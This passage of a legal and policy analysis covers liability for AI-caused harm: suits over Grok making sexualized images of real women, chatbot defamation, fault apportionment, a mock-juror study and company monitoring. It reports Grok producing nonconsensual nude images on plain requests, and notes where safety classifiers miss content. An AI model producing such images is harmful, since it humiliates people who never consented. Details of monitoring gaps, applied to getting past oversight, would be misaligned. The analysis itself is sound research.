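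### Knowing help and intended help

Victims who can't use the rule on republication need another legal basis for suing the toolmaker. The oldest is aiding and abetting, and the leading modern decision on it is *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). After an Islamic State gunman killed a man in an Istanbul nightclub, the man's relatives sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an anti-terrorism statute. They argued that the companies knew the group was using their services to recruit and raise money, and did too little to stop it.

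The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. An aider must give knowing and substantial assistance, which the Court described as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in someone else's wrong. Offering the group the same service as everyone else and failing to remove it did not meet that standard. The Court added that plaintiffs need stronger evidence of intent when the help is distantly connected to the wrong.

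xAI was much closer to each image than Twitter was to the attack. Grok received a particular request about a particular woman and made the picture, which is about as substantial as assistance gets. Knowledge is harder to prove, since no employee read the request. The plaintiffs' best evidence is probably the timing. By the second week of January the company knew what large numbers of users were doing with Grok, and it went on making images for those who paid. A plaintiff must also show that the user committed a legal wrong, because a company can't be liable for aiding something lawful.

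In copyright, the test is now stricter. Record companies had sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices about subscribers they accused of sharing pirated music, according to Heitner Legal's *Supreme Court Draws a Line on Contributory Infringement in Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026), and a jury awarded them $1 billion. On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court threw out the award in *Cox v. Sony*, holding that contributory liability, meaning liability for another person's infringement, requires intent. A plaintiff can prove intent only by showing that the company induced the infringement or tailored its service to it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that Cox should win but would have let copyright owners rely on aiding and abetting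 as well, according to Mayer Brown (2026).

*Cox* applies directly only to copyright, though Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability* describes possible implications for generative AI. If courts applied the *Cox* test to sexual images, an app sold for undressing people in photographs would fail it. A general image editor would not count as tailored to abuse, because people mostly use it lawfully.

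Plaintiffs suing xAI would do better to argue inducement. Virginia alleges that the company marketed a "spicy mode," and that Grok's published instructions included "assume good intent" and a statement that the word "girl" does not necessarily mean a child. In response, xAI can point to Musk's January post on X that the adult setting was for imaginary people and "not real ones," and can argue that advertising lawful nudity is different from encouraging customers to digitally undress real people. A court would have to decide whether the marketing invited the abuse or merely made it more likely, and under *Cox* only the first would be enough.

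### Carelessness and defective design

Other theories of liability do not require intent. Under one, which some legal scholars call negligent enablement, a company is liable for carelessly giving another person the means to do harm. The decorator in *Stansbie*, who left a house unlocked, lost on much the same principle. The difficulty is showing that the company owed the victim a duty of care. American courts don't usually expect people to protect strangers from the acts of third parties, so a plaintiff has to give some reason for an exception.

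In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that handgun makers owed the families of shooting victims no duty of care in how they marketed and distributed guns. The makers could foresee that some guns would reach criminals, but the court held that foreseeability alone does not create a duty. It also stressed how many people stood between a factory and a shooting. xAI, however, supplied images through Grok directly to the people who asked for them, and it could have declined the requests. That gives a plaintiff a better argument for a duty than the families had, although courts have hardly begun to consider it for AI companies.

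A design claim targets the product. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement on product liability, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Unlike Walters in his case against OpenAI, the plaintiffs here can point to competitors. The three plaintiffs who sued in March contrast xAI with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Law360's *Grok Makes Child Abuse Images For XAI's Profit, Victims Say* (2026). Virginia alleges that most major developers built their products to refuse sexual images. The restrictions xAI introduced in January suggest that an alternative was available, although rules of evidence limit how plaintiffs can use changes made after an injury.

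They also have to show that Grok is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let design claims go ahead against Character.AI, a chatbot company, so long as they concerned the app and not the ideas it expressed. That distinction is hard to apply to a picture, which is both the output of the design and the expression. The type of harm is another obstacle, because product liability developed around physical injuries and damaged property, and courts are cautious about using it, or negligence, to compensate people for humiliation or lost money alone.

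Design claims are attractive partly because they may avoid Section 230. In March 2026, a Minnesota judge let the state's lawsuit against TikTok continue because it concerned how the app's features "are designed to facilitate known harm" and not particular videos, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office reports in *Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against TikTok* (2026). Claims about false safety promises can fail. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that a federal judge in California held that Section 230 barred a lawsuit accusing Google of advertising its app store as safe while it carried cryptocurrency scams. The judge let the plaintiffs rewrite their complaint. Virginia and Oregon can distinguish that case from theirs because scammers had made the apps, whereas Grok itself made the images. Judge Seeborg relied on a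 similar difference in *Bouck*.

### Statutes on intimate images

The federal Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including a realistic fake. For a fake image of an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it. Platforms have 48 hours to take an image down after a valid request from the victim. Because the crime requires knowing publication, merely foreseeing that somebody will misuse a tool is not an offense under the Act.

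The act would have given Al-Khatahtbeh little help. Its removal rule did not bind platforms until May 19, 2026, more than four months after she first reported the images. The law covers nudity and sexual acts, so a picture of her in a bikini or without her hijab falls outside it. It creates no right for victims to sue, and it does not punish making an image that nobody publishes. Grok both made the images and posted them, which raises the question of whether the company counts as the publisher, and Congress may not have expected that. Even if it does, a prosecutor would still have to prove that it published them knowingly.

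A Minnesota law enacted on May 7, 2026, by a combined vote of 197 to 1, prohibits companies from letting users create a realistic image of an identifiable person that shows an intimate body part not visible in the original photograph. Companies face penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue. xAI challenged the law under the First Amendment. On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend it, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. A federal appeals court put the law on hold on October 2 in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota AI Nudification Ban* (2026). Neither court has decided whether the law is constitutional.

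### Should the maker of a general-purpose tool pay?

Toolmakers have a serious case that responsibility lies with the user. A man who asks for a nude picture of his neighbor knows that she never agreed to it. He picks the photograph, writes the request and usually decides who will see the result. The company that made the image editor knows none of this in advance, and an identical request could come from a woman editing her own photograph. Holding every toolmaker liable for every predictable misuse would also leave society with fewer useful tools. Lyons (2026), in *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision*, praises the Supreme Court for concentrating liability on those most responsible for the harm. The Sony standard dates from 1984, when the Court declined to hold Sony liable for what people copied on its video recorders.

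Minnesota's AI "nudification" law is not limited to images made without consent, and could even apply to people who edit pictures of themselves, according to Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026). xAI told the court that it had "no practical choice" but to restrict image editing, because the law put $500,000 at stake for each image and had no safe harbor for companies that take precautions. Ticong's *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (2026) reports that xAI had changed Grok in Minnesota by the time Judge Frank ruled. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota supported an early version of the bill but opposed the final one, which it thought did too little to protect free speech.

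Sony lost control of a video recorder once it had sold it, whereas xAI runs Grok on its own computers and receives both the photograph and the request before Grok makes anything. The company doesn't have to find out whether the woman in the picture consented, because it can decline to undress real people. Some users with harmless purposes would lose a feature, but that loss is small beside the harm to people who never used Grok. Suing the users afterwards is a poor substitute, because they are numerous and often anonymous, few could pay much, and nobody can recall an image once strangers have saved it. Judge Frank took a similar view when he called Minnesota's decision to regulate the tools "a direct response to the unique harms stemming from the new technology" (quoted in Klasfeld, 2026, *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*).

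This reply seems right where a company runs the model itself and the harm is obvious from the request. It supports a duty to have reasonable safeguards, which is less than Minnesota requires if xAI is reading the law correctly. Under such a duty, xAI would have a good defense if someone spent hours defeating its filters to get an image, but a poor one if, as Al-Khatahtbeh alleges, people only had to type a plain request under a stranger's photograph.

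The reply is weaker when the request looks innocent. A voice-cloning company that can recognize a president's voice still can't recognize the voice of most people's grandsons, and a script asking for money to be wired quickly might be for a play. The reply is also weaker when people run a downloaded model on their own machines, because the developer never sees their requests. The March lawsuit includes an intermediate case because it also concerns apps that other companies made under license from xAI, according to Lieff Cabraser's *Mark P. Chalos Featured on FOX13 Memphis* (2026). xAI's responsibility for those apps' images depends partly on whether it still processed the requests or could cut off an app that was generating abuse.

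## Dividing responsibility among company, user, sharer and platform

When an AI company and a sharer are both at fault for the same loss, often only the company can afford to pay. How much the victim collects then depends on how the law divides the loss between them, which varies by state.

### When one wrongdoer has no money

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a user that a local builder has gone bankrupt. The user posts the answer without checking it, and the builder loses a contract worth $100,000 in profit. A jury finds the company 20% at fault and the user, who has no money, 80% at fault.

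Under proportionate liability, also called several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. The company pays $20,000, and the builder does not recover the other $80,000. Under joint and several liability, the builder can collect the whole loss from any defendant who was at fault, so the company pays $100,000. The company can then bring a contribution claim against the sharer for the $80,000 it paid beyond its own share, but it will recover nothing unless the sharer comes into money.

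If the sharer could pay, the builder would collect $100,000 and the company would end up $20,000 poorer under either rule. The rules differ only in who bears the risk that a wrongdoer can't pay. Joint and several liability puts that risk on the company, which was at least partly at fault, rather than on the builder, who did nothing wrong. The objection is that a company found 1% at fault could have to pay nearly everything, which gives victims a reason to look for a rich defendant who was only slightly at fault.

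Many states have compromised. Some hold a defendant liable for the whole loss only if its share of the fault reaches a threshold, often 50% or 51%. California applies joint and several liability to economic losses, such as the builder's contract, but proportionate liability to pain and humiliation. Other rules reassign the share that nobody can collect. American courts and legislatures usually do this in proportion to the remaining parties' fault, according to Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*

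The table shows what the builder collects. The last column assumes that the sharer was 70% at fault and the builder 10%, perhaps for ignoring the customer's worried phone calls.

| Rule | Builder blameless | Builder 10% at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionate liability | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $100,000 | $90,000 |
| Joint and several liability only for a defendant at least 51% at fault | $20,000 | $20,000 |
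| Reassignment of the sharer's unpaid share | $100,000 | $66,667 |

In the last row, the company was twice as much at fault as the builder, so it pays its own $20,000 plus two-thirds of the sharer's unpaid $70,000. A few states still follow a harsher rule, contributory negligence, under which a victim who is even 1% at fault collects nothing.

A sharer with legal immunity can leave the same gap in compensation as one with no money. Utah reassigns the fault of immune people only if their combined share is less than 40%. If a court there treated Section 230 as that kind of immunity, the builder would collect only $20,000, even if the sharer were a millionaire. Platforms have the same protection, so they will seldom contribute anything in an American defamation case.

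These percentages matter only if the company and the sharer are liable for the same loss, and in defamation they may not be. In *Lehner v. Kelley* (Wisconsin Supreme Court, 1934), a weekly newspaper with a circulation of about 700 had reprinted a false report about a lawyer, taken from a larger paper, the *Oshkosh Northwestern*. The lawyer had already settled with the *Northwestern*, and the weekly argued that the settlement also covered its reprint because reprinting was a natural result of the first article. The court agreed that the settlement would cover the reprint if the *Northwestern* were liable for it, since nobody can collect twice for one loss. But Wisconsin's rule at the time was much like New York's, and the court held that each newspaper owed only for the damage its own article had done.

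Under that rule, the builder could collect nothing from the AI company for the sharer's post, however the jury divided the blame. Where courts follow the Restatement, the company and the sharer can both be liable for the lost contract, and the choice between the rules in the table could make a difference of $80,000.

### How mock jurors divided the blame

Juries decide the percentages, and some jurors may want to blame the AI system itself. Nguyen and colleagues recruited 199 Americans online to act as jurors in an experiment published in November 2026. Each considered two of four invented cases in which someone lost $100,000. The cases involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan that ended in a hospital stay, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

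The experiment had three rounds. Jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the AI system, the company that deployed it and the person who used it. They then learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and divided the fault again among the other three. In the final round they studied rules such as joint and several liability, and an on-screen calculator showed what each answer would cost the parties.

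In the first round, 190 jurors passed the attention checks in both of their cases, and 69 of them (36%) gave the AI system some fault at least once. Jurors did this most often when the company's product had clearly contributed to the loss, in 40% of the answers about the manuscript and 37% of those about the deleted data. One juror gave the system 65% of the fault for the deletion and would not blame the company separately because the company "wasn't directly involved."

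In 97 answers, jurors gave the AI system a share of responsibility that they later had to reassign. Three jurors began with identical answers in the manuscript case but reassigned the AI system's 15% differently.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, first round | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A, second round | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B, second round | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
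| Juror C, second round | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Nguyen and colleagues used two measures of how often blame "leaked" from the AI system to the user or the victim. On one measure, the company should take over the AI system's whole share, so any noticeable rise in the user's or the victim's share counts as a leak. Jurors B and C both show a leak by this measure, as do 71 of the 97 answers (73%). Blame leaked only to the user in 31 of those answers, only to the victim in 23, and to both in 17.

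The other measure assumes that everyone's share should grow in proportion once the AI system is removed. Juror B scaled the shares almost exactly this way, so only Juror C counts. On this measure, blame leaked in 26 of 95 answers, or 27%. (Two jurors had given the AI system all of the fault, which left no other shares to scale up.) The gap between 73% and 27% comes mostly from people like Juror B, who neither singled out the user or the victim nor made the company absorb the AI system's share.

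The more useful figure depends on what an AI system resembles in law. An employer normally must take on an employee's whole share of the fault, which would support the 73% measure. When a wrongdoer is bankrupt, courts usually scale up the other shares, as the 27% measure does. The comparison with an employee seems closer, because the company chose to put the system to work and controls it. But a juror may blame the system and still think the company took reasonable care, so the 73% figure does not mean that most of these jurors made a mistake. The 27% figure is better evidence of a bias against users and victims. Juror C more than doubled the victim's share without learning anything new about what the victim had done, and under most rules this would make the victim lose $15,000 of compensation.

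The fake kidnapping case most resembles the harms caused by sharing. A fan makes several recordings of an influencer's voice crying for help, one with an AI tool and the others with ordinary voice-cloning software, and posts them on a fan forum. An unknown scammer plays one to the influencer's husband, who sends $100,000 without calling her first. The police can't tell which recording the scammer used.

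Nguyen and colleagues wrote the facts to suggest that the fan was 80% at fault, the family 20% and the AI company not at all. The average answers in the second round were close to that. In one of the two groups that considered the case, 44 of 52 answers put the company's share at exactly 0%. The averages don't show the disagreement about the family, however. In the other group, only 7 of 44 answers put the family's share between 1% and 20%, and the other 37 put it at either zero or more than 20%.

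These jurors were willing to hold a sharer responsible for a crime he had neither intended nor known about. But the form had no line for the scammer, so jurors had to assign the scammer's share of the blame to somebody else. The company's 0% also reflects the lack of any evidence given to jurors that its recording was the one the scammer played. They might have answered very differently if the police had traced that recording.

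In the final round, few jurors changed their answers in a way that affected who would pay. Among jurors who had studied a rule with a sharp threshold, 10 of 258 answers crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who had studied only proportional rules. One juror raised the company's share from 10% to 51%, just enough to make it liable for everything. That juror justified the change by assuming that the company had promised to keep the manuscript safe, which the case description did not say.

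Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers could apply joint and several liability to careless deployers and users of generative AI without much risk that jurors would invent fault to make a rich company pay. Their evidence is thin. They estimated that teaching jurors about joint and several liability raised the share of answers that assigned the company any fault by 0.6 percentage points, but the data fit anything from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 7.5. They also did not tell jurors whether the user had any money, and jurors have most reason to stretch the facts when they know the user is broke. Joint and several liability would also not help in the 23 answers where blame moved only to the victim.

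Real juries may behave differently in other ways. The participants worked alone from a one-paragraph description, while real jurors hear witnesses and lawyers and then have to persuade one another. All of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey did not finish it. None of the cases involved defamation, where victims have rarely done anything that jurors could blame them for. Court records can't show how much blame real jurors would assign to an AI system, because real verdict forms do not list the system as a party.

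### Whether suing sharers makes companies less careful

Allowing victims to sue sharers as well as the company can weaken the originator's incentive to take care, even though it might seem to give everybody a reason to be careful. Ronen Perry, a law professor at the University of Haifa, calls this the dilution of liability in *The Law and Economics of Online Republication*.

Suppose a company could prevent a $100,000 loss by spending $30,000. If it alone is liable, it saves $70,000 by preventing the loss. If four sharers are also liable and all five split the loss equally, the company would pay only $20,000, so it saves $10,000 by letting the loss happen.

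One objection is that every repost reaches new people and adds to the harm, so sharers do not simply divide a fixed loss. Perry accepts this but argues that dilution can still occur, and that suing many sharers is also expensive for the courts and the parties. He would normally hold only the originator liable, with exceptions when the originator is anonymous, cannot pay, or could not have foreseen who would repeat or read the statement. Sharers would still be liable for any unlawful material they added.

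An AI company is usually easy to identify and able to pay, and it can expect people to share its model's answers, so Perry's exceptions would seldom apply. But his argument works only if the originator is liable for the sharing. In New York, the originator usually is not liable, and after *Walters* a company that took ordinary care may owe nothing anywhere in the country. If sharers are exempt too, nobody has a financial reason to prevent the harm. Dilution also depends on how courts divide the loss. Under joint and several liability, a company still pays the full $100,000 if its fellow defendants have no money, so adding them to the case does not weaken its incentive.

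The main rival to Perry's approach comes from the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply, even if that isn't the originator. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers about named people, users want to post 2,000 of them, and users and software can check answers equally well. If each user needs ten minutes, worth $5, to check an answer before posting it, the checks cost $10,000 in all. Software that checks all million answers at half a cent each would cost the company $5,000, and it would also catch falsehoods that nobody was going to post. At two cents an answer, the software would cost $20,000, and it would be cheaper for users to do the checking.

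Many sharers who believe an answer would probably not check it even if they could be sued, while software can check every time. The easiest safeguard also changes as a falsehood spreads. The company is best placed to stop a model from repeating the same error to thousands of users. Only the sharer knows that a particular answer is about to reach 50,000 followers. Once someone has reported a spreading post, the platform can remove it more easily than the company or most readers can.

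Both approaches hold the company responsible when a model keeps repeating a falsehood that the company knows about. They differ on one-off errors that a sharer could have disproved in a minute, since Perry would excuse the sharer and Calabresi's test might not. Calabresi's test seems better for these errors, because no company can yet remove all of them and the sharer's care may be the only protection left. Even so, suing a sharer who has no money will not compensate the victim, and people who expect never to pay have little reason to check.

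The need to compensate victims is a separate argument for company liability. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a California case about an exploding bottle, Justice Roger Traynor reasoned that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers. Nguyen and colleagues think his reasoning applies to most AI companies too, though they accept that joint and several liability could slow smaller ones.

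### Europe's rule on defective products

The European Union has gone furthest toward putting the whole loss on the company, but only for some kinds of harm. Its product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers products, including software, that companies put on the EU market from December 9, 2026. Victims have to prove that a product was defective and caused their injury, but not that the company was careless. Courts can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof too difficult.

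Under Article 13, a company's liability does not shrink because someone else also contributed to the damage. Suppose a chatbot wrongly says that a poisonous mushroom is safe, a user posts the answer in a foraging group, and another member eats the mushroom and needs treatment costing €100,000. If a defect in the chatbot helped cause the poisoning, the company owes the full €100,000, even if a court would put 80% of the fault on the user. National law may let the company recover some of that money from the user. The company may owe less if the victim was careless.

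The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), property damage and loss of data, with exceptions for professional use. Only people can claim, not companies. Under the preamble to the *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), purely economic losses and invasions of privacy do not create liability by themselves. Ashley MacIsaac's canceled concert and Wolf River's canceled contracts would therefore fall outside the directive. A woman humiliated by a fake nude image could claim only if she suffered a recognized psychological injury. Victims can still rely on national defamation law, as the publishers in Munich did.

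Even the mushroom case is uncertain, because the preamble states that "information" is not a product and gives the content of e-books as an example. A company could argue that a chatbot's answer is no different from a page in a bad field guide. The victim could reply that the defective product is the AI system, which the preamble expressly treats as a product, and that the answer is only how the defect caused harm. The victim's argument seems stronger, since otherwise an AI system that mostly produces text could hardly ever be defective, but courts could read the wording differently.

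Products already on the market stay under the EU's 1985 directive. Companies update chatbots every few months, so courts will have to decide when a chatbot has changed enough to count as a new product.

### California and Colorado

In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm." This rule is in Civil Code section 1714.46, usually called AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as narrow.

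When legislators considered the bill in June 2025, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) noted that no defendant was known to have succeeded with this excuse. It gave the example of Air Canada, which told a Canadian tribunal that its website's chatbot was "a separate legal entity" after the chatbot promised a grieving passenger a discount that did not exist. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay him C$812.02.

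Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that the bill might stop companies from presenting evidence about causation, foreseeability or other people's fault. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 316*, expressly allows all three, so the company in the builder's case can still argue that the sharer was 80% to blame. AB 316 has roughly the same effect in court as the second round of Nguyen and colleagues' study, because it removes the AI system as a target for blame but lets jurors shift that blame to the user or the victim.

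Colorado has divided responsibility between developers and deployers, but only in discrimination cases. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated tools that influence decisions about things like jobs, housing, loans and insurance. The governor signed it on May 14, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. If one of these tools contributes to unlawful discrimination, courts must divide fault between developer and deployer according to how much each was to blame. The act creates no new joint and several liability, so if a developer is 20% at fault and the bankrupt company that used its tool is 80% at fault, a victim who lost $100,000 may collect only $20,000, unless existing Colorado law allows more.

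A developer is also liable under the act only if the deployer used the tool in a way that the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. If lawmakers extended that limit to chatbots, it would exclude many cases, because companies could forbid users to publish accusations about real people and then deny liability when users did. Colorado's act already exempts a general chatbot if nobody markets it for decisions such as hiring and its usage policy prohibits that use. The act gives victims no new right to sue (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026), and it has no rule for members of the public who share a false answer.

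### Terms of service

AI companies also use contracts to shift responsibility to their users. OpenAI's *Service terms* let people build and share customized versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, and make the builder "solely responsible" for any output based on the instructions and files the builder added. The clause applies "as between you and OpenAI," which limits it to disputes between the company and the builder. A defamed stranger never accepted those terms and can still sue OpenAI. The terms also don't bind a later sharer who saw only a screenshot and has never used the product.

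The clause could still affect who ultimately pays. If OpenAI had to pay a victim $100,000, it might use the contract to demand the full amount from the builder. An ordinary contribution claim would let it recover only the portion that matches the builder's share of the fault.

Lawmakers have started to limit such contracts. The EU directive bars companies from using a contract to reduce what they owe an injured person. Colorado goes further in a narrower field. It voids clauses that shift the cost of a developer's or deployer's own discrimination to the other, although both may still buy insurance. Neither law would stop OpenAI from enforcing its clause against someone whose GPT produced defamatory statements about a builder or a dentist in the United States, although OpenAI could not collect from a person with no money.

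## What companies can monitor and when they should act

How much blame an AI company deserves for a falsehood depends partly on whether it could have noticed it and how it responded to complaints. A company can check the conversations on its own servers, look for patterns across many of them, and search the public internet for copies of what its model wrote. Searching the internet is the hardest of these, although much of the harm from sharing happens there.

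### Conversations on the company's servers

When someone uses a hosted chatbot, the prompt and the answer pass through the deployer's computers. Deployers commonly check this traffic with classifiers, programs trained to sort text into categories such as "sexual content" or "harmless." A classifier can block an answer before the user sees it, or flag the conversation for staff to review.

Classifiers are useful for catching plainly harmful requests, like many of those people made to Grok. They are much less useful for catching invented facts, because a false statement that a dentist lost her license looks just like a true statement about a different dentist. A classifier can detect that an answer accuses a named person of wrongdoing, but a person or another system must then check the accusation against an outside source.

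Even when the requests themselves are harmful, classifiers miss some of them, and they also flag harmless ones. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) had Anthropic's model Claude score a random sample of conversations for how concerning they were, then compared the scores with the flags from the company's safety classifiers. Across groups of similar conversations, the two measures agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers often wrongly flagged players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures and people who wanted help with their résumés, perhaps because résumés contain so much personal information. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text and flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. Tamkin and colleagues treated Claude's scores as correct, so their comparison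 can't reveal errors that Claude and the classifiers share.

Companies can't review every conversation. Anthropic excludes certain business customers whose contracts bar it from retaining their data, and developers can't see conversations with downloaded models.

### Patterns across many conversations

Companies can rarely tell from a single conversation that several accounts are working together or that a model keeps making the same mistake. OpenAI (2025) says its investigations focus on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions." Anthropic built Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to find patterns without having staff read millions of chats.

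Clio first has a model briefly describe each conversation, leaving out private details. Software converts the descriptions into lists of numbers, giving similar descriptions similar numbers, and uses these to group the conversations. Another model writes a title and summary for each group. Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and a final automated check removes summaries that still include private information. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio put 94% in the right broad category.

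For safety work, Anthropic turns off the minimum group size and the last privacy check, and a few authorized employees can trace results to individual accounts. In one case, Clio grouped many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff concluded that the accounts were part of a coordinated spam operation and removed them.

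Clio would probably not detect a chatbot telling 100 people the same lie about a local builder. In the uses that Tamkin and colleagues describe, it groups conversations mainly by what users asked for, so it would put these 100 in with many others about builders. Its ordinary version is designed to omit anything that could identify a private person or a small business, and it may also miss discussions of some public figures. It cannot detect what users do with an answer.

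A company could build a tool that searches stored answers for accusations, groups them by the person accused, and checks those about the people named most often. This tool might have caught Meta AI's repeated story about Starbuck. It would also create a file of named people and the crimes the model's answers attribute to them, which the company would have to keep secure.

### Copies on the public internet

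Deployers usually lose track of an answer once a user copies it. A company may be able to count visits to a public link the user created, but it gets no signal when someone posts a screenshot or pastes the text into a group chat, so its staff have to search for those copies.

When OpenAI's investigators suspect an influence operation, meaning a covert attempt to sway public opinion, they examine what suspicious accounts have generated and search social media for matching text. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network, who generated seven tweets with one prompt. The investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most-viewed tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while the least-viewed, from an account with 827 followers, had 57.

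OpenAI concluded that the difference in views probably came mainly from how many followers each account had. Someone at the company could have read all seven tweets as the model wrote them and still not known which one would reach a large audience. That depended on who posted each tweet, which the company learned only afterwards.

Searching for matching text works best when people share the text unchanged. Two of the operations OpenAI described removed em-dashes from ChatGPT's writing, apparently to hide where it came from. Investigators still recognized the articles, but a paraphrase or a cropped screenshot would be harder to find. A watermark may help trace some altered copies. These searches miss most private messages.

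Operators also use several companies' models. One asked ChatGPT for image prompts to use with Google's Gemini, and a Russian operation described in OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) made videos for YouTube with other companies' AI tools. Companies can fill some of the resulting gaps in monitoring by sharing tips. OpenAI began investigating a campaign aimed at African countries after a lead from Meta.

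These methods are poorly suited to finding a chatbot's accidental errors, because investigators start from a suspicious account. A father who asks about a dentist and then warns other parents has done nothing to attract their attention. OpenAI's reports therefore provide evidence about how far deliberate campaigns spread, but very little about how far honest users spread a model's mistakes.

### How far AI-assisted campaigns have spread

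OpenAI grades campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020, before he joined OpenAI. The scale has six categories, based mostly on whether material has spread from where its operators planted it to new communities, platforms or media.

| Category | How far the material has spread | Examples that OpenAI reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Chinese campaigns about American data centers and tariffs |
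| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms | None of the campaigns discussed here |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | The Rybar network (top end) and the International Burke Institute (lower end) |
| 4 | Mainstream media | Campaigns in Argentina and in several African countries (both low end) |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people repeat it | None of the campaigns discussed here |
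| 6 | It leads to a policy response or a call for violence | None of the campaigns discussed here |

The Chinese campaigns described in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) drew little or no visible engagement. The Burke Institute presented itself as an expert community based in Israel, but the ChatGPT accounts promoting it were very likely in Russia. Of the 36 articles investigators checked on its website, 34 were copies of other people's work, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). The institute's social media posts typically got few views, though the Telegram channels connected to the operation generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

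A higher category does not necessarily mean a larger audience. The Argentine campaign defended an alleged cult leader, and its Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions. It still ranked above Rybar, whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, because Argentine news sites had published some of its articles. The African campaign reached Category 4 in the same way, with articles credited to a "Dr Manuel Godsin," who does not appear to exist.

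Wide reach also does not prove that anyone changed their mind. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* (2025) compares the Breakout Scale with five other frameworks and finds that most of them do not clearly separate potential impact, which analysts infer from measures such as views and shares, from actual effects on attitudes and actions. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that influence can be assessed rigorously only by comparing people's behavior with what they would probably have done otherwise. Courts make a similar comparison when a plaintiff claims that he lost a contract because of a false statement.

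The Breakout Scale is a poor guide to harm to one person. Before the press reported Ashley MacIsaac's canceled concert, the false summary about him would have ranked near the bottom of the scale, although he had already lost the work.

The Breakout Scale is also less suited to campaigns that don't seek a mass audience. In April 2025, Anthropic reported that an influence-for-hire operation had used Claude to help run fake social media personas for political clients. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* quotes Anthropic's view that such operations need measures "centered around relationship building and community integration," in addition to the Breakout Scale. In January 2025, Google's threat researchers instead counted who was using Gemini. Iranian groups accounted for three-quarters of the use by influence operators, but that figure measures activity, not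 reach.

The low grades in OpenAI's reports are mildly reassuring about deliberate campaigns, but OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, grades them itself and can count only the copies it finds. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused to help plan it, but the campaign went ahead. Later that month the user asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. Investigators found that the campaign's most-viewed meme on the art site Pixiv had 108 views, though the user also wrote that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

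### A duty to look and a duty to act

The law could require companies to search for falsehoods that nobody has reported, or to act only after somebody points one out. Lawmakers have been more willing to impose the second duty. American online services, for example, must report child sexual abuse material once they know of it, but federal law does not make them search for it. The European Union's Digital Services Act forbids governments to impose general monitoring on platforms, but a platform that knows it is hosting illegal content can lose its legal protection if it doesn't act promptly.

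Legislators wrote those rules for material that users supply. A company has a weaker case for not monitoring what its own model wrote, since a newspaper can't excuse a false article by saying that nobody there read it. But no staff could read everything a chatbot writes. A reasonable duty to monitor would probably require a company to test its model and sample its output, focusing mostly on accusations of crime or professional misconduct, and would not make the company liable for each error it missed.

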